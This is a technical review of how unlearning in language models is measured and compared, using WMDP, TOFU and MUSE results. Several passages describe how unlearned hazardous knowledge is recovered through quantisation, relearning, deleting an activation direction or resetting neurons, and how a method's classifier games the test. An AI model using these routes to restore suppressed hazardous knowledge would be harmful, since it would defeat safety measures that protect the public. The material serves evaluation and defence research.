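Extraction strength depends on how much of the answer the tester must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. If $k$ is the smallest number of tokens that is enough,

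$$\text{extraction strength} = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}.$$

A model that produces the whole answer unaided scores 1, and a model that can't supply the city must be given all six tokens and scores 0. The score also depends on word order. If the reference answer were "Lima is where the author was born", a model that can't supply the city might still complete the answer after being given the first word, and score 0.86. A related measure, exact memorisation, is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when given all the earlier ones. Both measure verbatim recall, so they can miss a paraphrase such as "Her birthplace is Lima".

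Multiple-choice accuracy, the usual measure on WMDP, is the share of questions on which the model picks the right letter. It is probably popular because it takes little compute and the score expected from guessing is known. According to Fan and colleagues, Che and colleagues based their robustness results on this measure alone. However, a model can lose the ability to pick the right letter while still retaining the facts.

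The entailment score is the share of questions for which a second model judges that the reference answer follows from the tested model's free-form reply. If the reference answer is Lima, "Her birthplace is Lima" should pass and "Cairo" should fail. The judge can be wrong, so Fan and colleagues scored the same replies with three judges. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 0.70, 0.72 and 0.62 on WMDP's biology questions, and the ranking of the unlearning methods changed little. Refusals and gibberish both count as zero. As with ROUGE, scoring one reply per question can miss answers that appear only in repeated sampling, and leak@k counts those answers.

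Membership scores test whether the model finds the forget set more familiar than similar texts it never saw. The simplest, LOSS, uses the average log-probability of a text's tokens. MinK averages only the least probable ones:

$$\text{MinK}(x) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{t \in E} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $E$ contains, say, the 20% of tokens that the model found most surprising. A text that the model has read should hold fewer big surprises. The tester then computes the AUC for telling forget-set texts from unseen ones. After perfect unlearning it should be close to the retrained reference's value, usually about 0.5. An AUC of 0.2 is a failure too, because the deleted texts then stand out as strangely unfamiliar. Even a perfect result on this measure concerns only familiarity, and an AUC over the whole forget set can hide a few badly exposed people.

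### OpenUnlearning's test of the measures

Researchers cannot check the accuracy of a measure on an ordinary unlearned model, because they don't know what knowledge the model retains. In OpenUnlearning, Dorna and colleagues avoided this problem by training models whose knowledge they controlled. They trained 30 versions of Llama-3.2-1B on material that included the facts about 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors, written as biographies, questions or paraphrases, and another 30 on similar material without those facts.

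Faithfulness is the chance that a measure gives a random model from the informed group, $M_+$, a higher score than a random one from the ignorant group, $M_-$:

$$\text{faithfulness} = P\big(m(M_+) > m(M_-)\big).$$

The two groups make 900 pairs. Extraction strength scored 0.92, which means it ordered about 828 pairs correctly. ROUGE scored 0.79, which means it ordered about 711 correctly.

To test robustness, Dorna and colleagues took roughly 400 models that they had unlearned with eight methods. For each measure, they dropped the models that had lost more than 20% of their utility and the models that the measure itself did not class as unlearned. The rest had passed. If the score then jumps after a mild change to the model, the pass was probably undeserved. For quantisation to 4 bits, with $m$ the score before and $m'$ the score after,

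$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m}{m'},\, 1\right).$$

A measure that doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 gets $Q = 0.5$. (As printed in OpenUnlearning, the labels for "before" and "after" are the wrong way round, and the formula would reward recovery. The version above is the restatement by Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*.)

Relearning needs a different formula because training on the forget set would teach the facts to any model. The rise $\Delta = m' - m$ in the unlearned model therefore has to be compared with the rise in the retrained reference:

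$$R = \min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{ref}}}{\Delta_{\text{unl}}},\, 1\right).$$

If the reference gains 0.2 and the unlearned model gains 0.4 from the same training, $R$ is 0.5. The unlearned model learned the facts twice as fast, presumably because it had retained part of them.

Robustness is the harmonic mean of $Q$ and $R$. Extraction strength was the most robust of the 12 measures, at 0.79. MinK, a membership score, was slightly more faithful than extraction strength, at 0.93, but its robustness was only 0.52. Dorna and colleagues therefore warn against relying on membership scores alone.

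With 30 models in each group, the difference in faithfulness between 0.92 and 0.93 is too small to be meaningful. The difference in robustness is much larger, but each measure is tested on a different set of models, because only the models it has passed are included. A strict measure may be tested only on well-unlearned models and look robust partly for that reason.

The faithfulness test's bigger weakness is that none of the 60 models went through unlearning. They either learned the facts normally or never saw them, whereas the difficult case is a model that learned the facts and then had them suppressed. The robustness test covers that case only indirectly. Both tests also use one small model and invented authors, and neither includes multiple-choice accuracy or the entailment score, so they don't directly show how to score WMDP.

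### Reading the activations instead of the answers

Lee, Kim and Jo repeated this test with 20 measures and 150 unlearned models. One of the measures was their own, the unlearning depth score, which uses activation patching: copying activations from one model into another to see what information they carry. For the author from Lima, it works like this:

1. Give the original model the question and the right answer, and record the log-probability of the key word, "Lima".
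2. Run the retrained reference on the same text. Copy its activations at one layer, at the point where it is about to predict "Lima", into the original model.
3. Record how far the log-probability falls. A large fall means that the original model has information at that layer which the reference lacks. Do this for every layer, and keep those where the fall exceeds 0.05.
4. Repeat the copying with activations from the unlearned model. If unlearning removed the information, the log-probability should fall just as far. If the information is still there, it should hardly fall.

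With $\Delta_l^{\text{ref}}$ and $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$ for the two falls at layer $l$, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ref}} \cdot \text{clip}\big(\Delta_l^{\text{unl}} / \Delta_l^{\text{ref}},\, 0,\, 1\big)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ref}}},$$

where "clip" keeps each ratio between 0 and 1. Suppose that two layers matter, the reference causes falls of 0.5 and 2.0, and the unlearned model causes falls of 0.1 and 1.6. The score is then (0.1 + 1.6) / 2.5 = 0.68. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 that it is as absent as in the reference.

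As a check, they scored models trained without part or all of the forget set. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama, a model trained without 10% of it scored 0.153, and one trained without half scored 0.496. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.101 and 0.455. A model trained without any of it scored exactly 1, but it was the reference model, so its score is not evidence that the method works.

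Lee, Kim and Jo also changed the robustness formulas. OpenUnlearning's $Q$ penalises a score only for rising, but a score can also fall because the model has broken. Fan and colleagues have a clear example from MUSE's Harry Potter task. After 4-bit quantisation, the RMU model's score on questions about the forget set fell from 24.44 to 8.16, while its score on the retain set fell from 59.55 to 25.84. Rounding had evidently damaged the model, yet $Q$ would be a perfect 1. The replacement penalises movement in both directions:

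$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|}, \qquad R = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{unl}} - \Delta_{\text{ref}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unl}}| + |\Delta_{\text{ref}}|}.$$

In the RMU example, the new $Q$ is 0.50.

The table gives OpenUnlearning's result before the slash and Lee, Kim and Jo's after it. The logit lens translates a middle layer's activations directly into word predictions.

| Measure | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning |
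|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.68 / 0.77 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.59 / 0.61 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.23 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.60 / 0.92 | 0.70 / 0.64 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.90 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 / 0.72 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.48 / 0.20 |
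| MinK | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.48 / 0.92 | 0.57 / 0.53 |
| Logit lens | – / 0.93 | – / 0.96 | – / 0.81 |
| Unlearning depth score | – / 0.97 | – / 0.97 | – / 0.90 |

Extraction strength ranks first among the 12 shared measures in both studies, which is the most dependable result here. Most of the other measures change rank between the two. The truth ratio drops from joint third to ninth, entirely because of relearning.

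MinK's quantisation result nearly doubles, and the new formula can explain only part of the increase. When a score rises, the formula turns an old value $q$ into $2q/(1+q)$, so an average of 0.48 could become at most about 0.65 on the same models. The rest of the increase must come from different models or a different set-up. The claim that quantisation makes membership scores unreliable therefore needs another test, but the scores' weakness under relearning appears in both studies.

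Lee, Kim and Jo also tried to repair the membership scores by comparing them with the retrained reference:

$$s = 1 - \min\left(\frac{|\text{AUC}_{\text{unl}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{ref}}|}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ref}}},\, 1\right).$$

This correctly gives a model with an AUC of 0.2 the same score as one with 0.8 when the reference has an AUC of 0.5. But it raised MinK's overall robustness only from 0.675 to 0.704.

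The depth score came first in a comparison that its own designers ran, using formulas they had rewritten, so an independent test would be useful. The score also needs a retrained reference model, so it can't be used on WMDP. It measures whether the *original* model can recover the fact from the unlearned model's activations. The noise from RMU may prevent this even when an attacker could still recover the fact, so a tester should remove the noise direction before measuring.

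### When a low score means a broken model

Fan and colleagues unlearned WMDP's biology material from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the results with multiple-choice and open-answer questions. On multiple choice, NPO and RMU look equally successful, with accuracies of 0.28 and 0.27, close to the guessing rate of 0.25. On open answers, the entailment score falls from 0.70 in the original model to 0.02 after NPO and 0.16 after RMU. NPO is clearly better by this measure, and the gap is far too large to be chance.

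One example shows how NPO gets the best result. The question concerns the risk of obtaining virus particles while synthesising a viral genome, and the right answer is B, "Re-creating dangerous pathogens". The models unlearned with NPO and RMU both choose D. When asked to answer freely, the NPO model repeats "@nate", and the RMU model produces a nearly grammatical but unrelated sentence. Neither reply entails the right answer, so both count as successful forgetting.

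A single question is weak evidence, but the utility scores are consistent with it. After unlearning, accuracy on MMLU was 0.46 with NPO and 0.60 with RMU. Fan and colleagues found a much wider gap on tasks that require writing, such as following instructions and solving mathematics problems. They conclude that NPO and related methods often make models forget too much, and that multiple-choice tests of utility don't reveal this.

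The entailment scores also lack a reference row for a model that never had the knowledge. If such a model would score 0.10, NPO's 0.02 is too low and RMU's 0.16 is nearly ideal. If it would score 0.02, RMU has left a good deal of the knowledge in place.

DPO, a form of refusal training, teaches the model to prefer refusing over giving the right answer. It has an entailment score of 0.24, so it leaks more knowledge than RMU. But the trained model follows instructions and solves mathematics problems about as well as the original, an advantage that multiple-choice scores don't show.

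Even within multiple choice, accuracy depends on how the tester scores replies that contain no answer letter. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) traces the low accuracy of some unlearned models to replies in the wrong format, and gives such replies 25% credit, the expected score from guessing. Doshi and Stickland counted only right answers. If unanswered questions received 25% credit, their Llama model's cybersecurity score after LLMU would rise from 1.0% to about 25.5%, and translation into Farsi would raise it only to about 33%. Reporting the share of readable replies alongside accuracy removes the ambiguity.

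### Ranking the answers instead of the letters

When WMDP appeared in March 2024, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told TIME that a sufficiently low score made it "very likely" that a system was safe (*Researchers Unveil Method to Purge AI of Dangerous Knowledge*). *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives good reason to doubt this. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material and found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

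Their test uses the full text of the answers instead of the answer letters. For each question, it computes the probability that the model gives to each of the four answers and checks which is highest. According to Infobae, they applied this test to 23 unlearned models, using the 1,987 WMDP cybersecurity questions. In 14 of the models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. On the standard test, which uses the letters, accuracy had dropped towards the guessing rate.

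"Most" is a coarse threshold, since models at 51% and 95% both count. A model that never learned any cybersecurity would probably also score above 25% on these questions, because those the original model got right include the easy ones. So some of the 14 may retain less knowledge than the figure suggests.

The other nine models cannot be assumed to have lost the knowledge either. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account whose title begins roughly "Anthropic exposes AI's fake forgetting", gives figures for models unlearned with two methods called K-FADE and CUT. The right answer ranked first on only 32% to 47% of the questions, so these models are presumably among the nine that passed the stricter test. After the researchers deleted a single direction from the activations, the share rose to between 72% and 84%. Deleting a direction cannot teach a model cybersecurity,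 so the models still had the knowledge after unlearning.

Shone and Dunlap also looked for the neurons responsible and found two mechanisms. The methods that score best on the standard test work like a backdoor. Infobae reports that certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than before unlearning, but stay weak on other text. These neurons output noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer. This agrees with an earlier paper, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024), which describes RMU as flooding the model with "junk" on hazardous text. Removing the junk mostly restored the model's coherence.

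After unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR, the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it in its late layers, and the damage extends to ordinary text. That would explain the gibberish in Fan and colleagues' example.

In some of the models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made suppressed answers rank first again, 凤凰网 reports. Resetting randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, which rules out the possibility that any small repair would have helped.

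WMDP tests whether a model can recognise the right answer among four. A model that can do this may still be unable to produce the answer unprompted, let alone guide someone through a cyberattack, and the study did not test those abilities. WMDP scores are therefore only a proxy for danger. TIME noted in 2024 that GPT-4 scored 82% on the biology questions, although research at the time suggested it was no more useful to a would-be bioterrorist than the internet.

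### Choosing measures by the kind of data

A developer should choose a measure based on what would count as a leak. For each kind of leak, the table lists a main measure, a second measure to catch what the first misses, and the model to compare against.

| What must be gone | Main measure | Also run | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim text | extraction strength on the protected passages | word overlap of many sampled continuations | retrained reference, or similar passages that the model never saw |
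| Facts | entailment score of open answers | truth ratio and leak@k; the depth score if a reference exists | retrained reference |
| Hazardous capability | ranking of the full answer texts, next to letter accuracy | open answers and practical tasks, before and after relearning | original model, and a model that never learned the material |
| Membership | true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, record by record | a before-and-after attack, if outsiders saw the original model | retrained reference |

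Extraction strength requires an exact match, which is useful for verbatim text but a drawback for facts, because an attacker who wants someone's address will accept it in any wording. For facts, it should only supplement other metrics, despite its good results on TOFU, which rely on fixed reference answers.

Hazardous capability is the hardest case because no score in use measures it directly. Ranking the answer texts takes little compute and would already have revealed remaining knowledge in 14 of the 23 models. Because K-FADE and CUT passed that test, a good result should count only if it also holds after relearning and after the deletion of a direction.

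A private medical record may need two rows of the table, facts and membership, because a model that answers "I don't know" to every question about the patient may pass the facts test but fail the membership test.

In every row, the tester also needs to run a utility test that requires the model to write, and to measure the share of its replies that are readable. Without these measurements, a model that prints "@nate" gets the best score in the table for facts.

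## Making the conditions equal

Two methods can get different scores on the same measure just because the tester treated them differently. Fan and colleagues' results from quantising models unlearned with NPO and RMU show how easily such differences mislead. The MUSE scores below, out of 100, measure word overlap with the right answers about the Harry Potter books. The WMDP scores are the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, and MMLU is the utility test.

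| Benchmark, method | Forget set, full precision | Forget set, 8-bit | Forget set, 4-bit | Utility, full precision | Utility, 8-bit | Utility, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, NPO | 2.10 | 2.12 | 30.30 | 55.31 | 52.89 | 48.79 |
| MUSE, RMU | 24.44 | 24.06 | 8.16 | 59.55 | 55.80 | 25.84 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| WMDP, RMU | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

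4-bit quantisation appears to undo NPO's unlearning on MUSE, where the forget-set score rises from 2.10 to 30.30, but not on WMDP, where the score stays at 0.28. Quantisation lowers RMU's forget-set score on MUSE, but mainly by damaging the whole model rather than by helping it forget. If the forget-set score had fallen in the same proportion as the score for retained knowledge, it would have dropped to 10.6, so general damage explains nearly all of the fall.

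Fan and colleagues conclude that the removal of particular texts, as on MUSE, is less stable under rounding than the removal of WMDP's knowledge. They may be right, but the two benchmarks also use different scores and probably different base models. NPO's steady 0.28 on WMDP is also weak evidence, because a model that can no longer pick the right letter can regain facts without regaining that ability.

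The methods also had different forget-set scores before rounding. On MUSE, NPO had lowered the score to 2.10 and RMU only to 24.44, so rounding could restore more in the NPO model. Dorna and colleagues ran their quantisation test on models unlearned at a low learning rate, which means small training steps, and rounding restores the most in such models. A method may therefore look fragile with small steps but not with larger ones.

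The table also has no row for a model that never read the books. On MUSE's news questions, the retrained reference scored 33.1. If a model that never read the books scored about the same on the book questions, NPO's 30.30 after rounding would not be a leak, and its 2.10 before rounding would be a sign of over-forgetting.

### Injected facts and pretraining knowledge

Sondej and colleagues left out TOFU and MUSE, which inject the forget set by fine-tuning, because Deeb and Roger had found that relearning recovers injected facts less easily. In Fan and colleagues' table, however, rounding restored injected knowledge in models unlearned with NPO but did not restore WMDP knowledge, which came from pretraining. So a tester correcting for injection can't assume that it always makes recovery harder.

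Injection also damages the model before unlearning starts. Fan and colleagues followed the TOFU and MUSE procedures, measured how well the models followed instructions before and after injection, and found substantial drops on both benchmarks. The usual way of reporting utility hides this loss. Dorna and colleagues, for example, divide each model's utility by that of the fine-tuned model, which scores 1.00 by definition. If injection lowers a score from 60 to 40 and unlearning leaves it at 40, the relative utility is 1.00, although the model has lost a third of its original score.

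Another difference is the format of the injected text. MUSE's released models learned from raw text, but the benchmark tests knowledge with questions. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) therefore describes fine-tuning the released model, before unlearning, on questions and answers from both the forget set and the retain set. The retrained reference gets the same fine-tuning, but only on the retain set's questions and answers. Without this fine-tuning, the reference might do worse just because it had less practice at answering questions.

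To isolate the effect of injection, a tester would need one base model, one question format, and two similar sets of facts, one from pretraining and one injected. The years of historical events and the invented birth years that Deeb and Roger used come close to this.

### The base model

NPO's score after an attack depends partly on how well the original model scored. In Sondej and colleagues' test with five worked examples before each WMDP question, NPO scored 0.511 on Llama-3.1-8B, nearly five times its 0.111 on Qwen3.5-9B. But the original Llama scored 0.517 and the original Qwen only 0.163. NPO therefore left 99% of the original score on Llama and 68% on Qwen, a much smaller but still real difference.

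The ranking of the methods can also change with the model. In the same test, SimNPO did better than RMU on Llama (0.148 against 0.294), while RMU did slightly better on Qwen (0.073 against 0.097).

Fan and colleagues repeated their comparison of NPO and RMU on Qwen2.5-14B. Free-form replies revealed the right answer to 28% of questions after NPO and 34% after RMU, compared with 2% and 16% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so NPO's large advantage nearly disappeared. NPO still damaged the model's writing, with an instruction-following score of 0.14 against RMU's 0.45. The experiment changed both the model's family and its size, so it can't show which mattered. For TOFU, Dorna and colleagues provide Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which let a tester vary size with far fewer other differences.

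### Questions that a method could prepare for

A comparison is also unequal if the designers of one method tailored it to the test. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested forgetting and retention with separate sets of questions. A model can pass such a test without forgetting anything if it detects which set each question comes from.

One test joins two TOFU questions in a single prompt. In one example, the prompt asks which author was born in Astana on a certain date (Nikolai Abilov, whom the model should forget) and which was born in Accra on another (Adwoa Ampomah, whom it should remember). The retrained reference model made up an answer about Abilov and named Ampomah correctly. A model trained to refuse through preference optimisation refused to answer either question. ECO, which corrupts prompt embeddings, relies on a classifier to detect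 forget-set questions. The classifier did not flag the prompt, and the model named both authors.

Preference optimisation and ECO did much worse on the retained authors over the full set of pairs than when each question was asked alone. Gradient ascent scored lower than both on single questions, but pairing hardly affected it. A benchmark with only single questions would miss gradient ascent's one advantage.

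Thaker and colleagues swapped "SARS-CoV-2" into the answer options of harmless questions. This lowered the accuracy of RMU+LAT, the version designed to be more robust, even more than that of plain RMU. RMU+LAT scored below the guessing rate in every subject they tested. They excluded questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the new option might have been correct.

They also found that ECO's classifier had learned to rely on a line that the test software puts before every question to name the subject. Many of the harmless subjects, but none of the hazardous ones, had "college" in their names. With that line removed, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

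Thaker and colleagues trained a classifier that shows how much access to the test questions helps. It did no better than chance on WMDP's multiple-choice questions when it was trained on the benchmark's unlearning texts. When trained on half of those questions and tested on the other half, it lowered biology accuracy to 31.7%, almost the same as RMU's 31.2%, and left accuracy on MMLU's virology questions at 49.4%, compared with 25.9% for RMU. RMU did much better on cybersecurity, lowering accuracy to 28.2%, compared with 39.8% for the classifier. Any comparison of the two should state that only the classifier had seen questions of this kind.

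Some papers train on the same questions they test with. Thaker and colleagues found this in work on PKU-SafeRLHF, even though that benchmark provides held-out questions. TOFU reuses its training questions in the test, so Dorna and colleagues switched to reworded ones. But a filter that looks for names still works on reworded questions. Thaker and colleagues' keyword filter for TOFU failed only on a question and answer that gave an author's last name alone. A fair test would give every method the same forget-set texts, keep the test questions and their format hidden, and include prompts that mix the forget and retain sets.

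### Equal damage or equal forgetting

Most unlearning methods can remove more knowledge if the developer accepts more damage to the model's other abilities, so comparing one setting of each method may only show which developer accepted more damage. A tester can hold the damage equal and compare the forgetting, as Sondej and colleagues do, or hold the forgetting equal and compare the damage. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) takes the second approach, matching the methods' forgetting scores as closely as possible before comparing what the models retain.

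Comparing methods at the same level of forgetting suits a provider with a legal duty to remove something, because the provider must reach a certain level however much that damages the model. The comparison fails if a method can't reach that level. For a company that will only release a model that is still useful, it makes more sense to compare methods at the same level of damage.

Sondej and colleagues measure damage by how far the model's predictions on ordinary text have moved from the original model's. With $\pi_o(w)$ and $\pi_\theta(w)$ for the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give to a possible next token $w$, the measure is the KL divergence

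$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_w \pi_o(w) \log \frac{\pi_o(w)}{\pi_\theta(w)}\right],$$

averaged over 128 Wikipedia passages. They set the limit at 0.01. If the original model were torn between two words at 50% each, a shift to 57% and 43% would use up this budget. They chose this measure over the ordinary loss on the retain set because it was less noisy and rose almost steadily during unlearning. The comparison then works as follows:

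1. Fix the damage budget before seeing any results.
2. Unlearn with each method, and measure the damage after every pass through the forget set.
3. Keep the last checkpoint that is still within the budget.
4. Attack that checkpoint and score what the attack recovers.

A single budget could favour a particular method, so they repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with budgets from 0.003 to 0.3. After relearning, the original model gave each token of the right answer an average probability of 16.8%. RepSelect's figure fell from 7.7% at the tightest budget to 0.5% at the loosest, while the five other methods stayed above 11.0% at every budget. Even at its tightest budget, RepSelect therefore beat the other methods at any budget, so its lead does not depend on which of these budgets the tester picks.

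The same test shows that equal KL divergence does not guarantee equal utility. With budgets up to 0.03, RepSelect's accuracy on MMLU was between 0.687 and 0.704, close to the original model's 0.713. It fell to 0.614 at 0.1 and to 0.494 at 0.3, while the other methods stayed between 0.68 and 0.72 at every budget. A tester who used only the loosest budget would have credited RepSelect with excellent forgetting and no more loss of utility than the other methods. It is safer to match the methods on one measure of utility and check them on another, preferably one that requires the model to write text.

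### Why OpenUnlearning's ranking changes

Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU, using Llama-3.2-1B and 27 tuning trials per method. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on forgetting, privacy and utility. The forgetting score (which they call memorisation) combines four measures of how much the model still retains, reversed so that a higher score means it retains less. The privacy score measures how closely the model matches the retrained reference on four membership tests. The utility score combines TOFU's own utility measure with a check for gibberish.

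In the table, IdkNLL and IdkDPO train the model to answer "I don't know", AltPO trains it to give plausible false answers, and UNDIAL trains it on its own predictions, adjusted to make the words it should forget less likely. Both overall scores are harmonic means.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
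| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

SimNPO ranks first with a score of 0.53, and gradient difference ranks last. Without the privacy score, gradient difference ranks first with 0.87 and SimNPO drops to sixth.

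The retrained reference explains the reversal. It has never seen the forgotten authors, yet its forgetting score is only 0.31, because a model can predict much of an answer's wording without knowing the fact. The ideal forgetting score is therefore about 0.31, not 1. Gradient difference's 0.97 means that the model finds the right answers far less likely than an ignorant model would, and the membership tests detect this. Without the privacy score, nothing penalises over-forgetting. The reference itself would then get 0.47, so six of the eight methods would rank above perfect unlearning. (Dorna and colleagues print 0.58 for the reference in both rankings, but 0.31 and 0.99 give 0.47.)

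The choice of average also affects the ranking. With an ordinary average of the same three scores, SimNPO would still be first at 0.65, but gradient difference would rise from last to second at 0.59. *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) used an ordinary average to compare methods for models that handle images as well as text. Two methods scored 0.647, above the 0.638 of a reference model trained only on the retain set.

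Dorna and colleagues also included privacy in the ranking but left it out of the tuning, because a developer would usually have no retrained reference. For each method, they chose the trial with the best harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. This rule favours settings that forget as much as possible, which the final ranking penalises. Gradient difference may well have had a gentler trial that would have ranked higher. SimNPO's best result under the tuning rule was 0.49, so none of its trials can have forgotten much more while keeping full utility. It may have ranked first partly because its search range left little room to over-forget.

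SimNPO leads RMU by 0.01, with no estimate of how much the scores vary by chance. The comparison supports the claim that both methods came closer to the reference than the other six on this small model with these settings, but not that SimNPO is better than RMU.

### Tuning effort

Using the same settings for every method is also unfair, because a single shared setting can give a misleading ranking. In a comparison on models that handle images and text, *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that RMU clearly beat KL Min at a learning rate of 0.00001, where KL Min seemed to do nothing, but that KL Min won by a wide margin at 0.00005.

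Good settings for one benchmark may not suit another. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) notes that some methods need much smaller learning rates on RWKU than on question-and-answer data such as TOFU. Training length may also need to differ between methods. In *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs*, two methods whose losses have no lower bound stop after 1 to 2.5 passes through the data, because the full 10 would destroy the model's utility.

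Every method therefore needs its own search, and the searches need similar numbers of trials because the best of many trials benefits from luck. Suppose repeated runs of a method vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 27 runs will be about 4 points above the method's average, and the best of three only about 1.7. A new method with 27 trials could beat an equally good old one with three by more than 2 points.

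Even when methods get the same number of trials, those with more settings can have fewer values tried for each. The grids that Dorna and colleagues list contain 20 to 27 combinations. Gradient difference has two settings, so its trials cover five learning rates and four weights for the retain set. SimNPO has more settings, and three of them get only two values each. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) uses a fixed budget of nine runs in one of its tests. Gradient ascent has only a learning rate to tune, so its runs cover nine learning rates, while the other methods' runs combine three learning rates with three values of one other setting.

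That paper's main comparison reports each method's Pareto frontier, rather than a single best run. The frontier is the set of runs that no other run of the same method beats on both forgetting and utility. This is more informative because readers can compare the methods at the level of utility they need.

Cost limits how thoroughly each method can be tuned. A single final evaluation in *Learning What to Forget* cost about $180 because another language model judged the answers. At that price, judging 27 trials for each of eight methods would cost almost $39,000. The paper instead tunes on a cheap substitute measure and uses the language model to judge only the selected models. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) attributes a substantial part of the practical cost of unlearning to repeated tuning, so the number of trials each method needs is also worth comparing.

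Sondej and colleagues ran 30 trials for every combination of method, model and dataset, which took 945 GPU-hours. Their main chart shows the average of the ten best trials for each combination. They acknowledge that this makes every method look better and could favour those whose results vary most, so they also report the median trial. By that measure, most competing methods barely unlearned anything, and RepSelect kept most of its lead.

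The median has its own bias, because it depends on how wide a range the tester searched. The search for RMU varied one setting by a factor of 100,000, so many of its trials may have had little chance of working. Comparing the ten best trials is probably fairer here, and RepSelect wins on both measures.

The RepSelect paper also reports that one RepSelect run takes 5 to 20 minutes, while a search for one of the other methods takes about 5 hours. This compares a single run with a search of 30 runs. The median search took 3.6 hours for RepSelect and 4.9 hours for the others. The larger difference in time holds only if RepSelect works without a search, which it does according to the paper, apart from one optional setting.

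### Attack settings and chance

An attack can fail because its learning rate is wrong for the model, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. When Sondej and colleagues tried to relearn WMDP's biology facts while avoiding the 512 strongest directions, they ran the attack at 1, 3 and 10 times the learning rate of ordinary relearning. Higher rates recovered no more of the facts, and the highest destroyed the model, which suggests that the attack was not limited by too low a rate. They ran this search only for this attack. Ordinary relearning seems to have used one learning rate against every unlearning method, and that rate may have suited some of the unlearned models better than others.

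A fair search over step sizes could go like this:

1. Start from a step size that works for fine-tuning the original model, and try a third of it and three times as much.
2. Test the model after every pass through the attack's texts and keep the highest score, since a real attacker would stop at the best point.
3. If the best result is at the edge of the range, extend the range in that direction.
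4. Stop increasing the step size once the model's ordinary abilities collapse.
5. Run the same search on every unlearned model, the original model and the retrained reference, so that each gets the same chance of a lucky result.

The amount of text and the number of steps should stay fixed while the step size varies. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether an attack did better because it was better tuned or because it used more text or steps.

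Random seeds determine, among other things, the order in which a model sees its training texts. *Forget What Comes Next* uses the same seed for all methods within a benchmark. This removes one source of unfairness, but a single seed can't show whether another would have changed the order. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) makes its comparisons in pairs that share the seed, the training objective and the number of weights that may change, then looks at the difference within each pair:

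$$\Delta J(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[J_i(A) - J_i(B)\big],$$

where $J_i$ is a method's forgetting minus its damage in pair $i$. Suppose that method A scores 40, 50 and 60 with three seeds, and method B scores 37, 48 and 56. The scores of each method vary by about 20 points, which would hide the average gap of 3 if the tester compared them separately. Within the pairs, A wins by 3, 2 and 4 points, so its lead looks much more reliable. The paper also reports the median difference and the numbers of wins, ties and losses, which show whether one extreme pair produced the average.

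Error bars do not always measure how much a result varies by chance between runs. Fan and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.18 for RMU's open-answer score, which they calculated by repeatedly resampling the test questions. The interval shows how much the score depends on the choice of questions, but not how much it would change if they ran RMU again. The error bars in Sondej and colleagues' main chart show the spread over the ten best trials, which mixes chance with differences in settings.

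### Settings to publish

| Condition | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Base model | exact name, version and size; the original model's score after each attack |
| Origin of the knowledge | pretraining or injection; format of any injected text; utility before and after injection |
| Test questions | whether the designers or the method saw the questions or their format; results on prompts that mix forget-set and retain-set questions |
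| Unlearning strength | forget-set score before the attack, next to the retrained reference's |
| Utility | the measure used for matching and its limit; results at other limits; a second measure that requires writing |
| Tuning | search ranges, number of trials, computing time and the rule for choosing the best trial; results of all trials |
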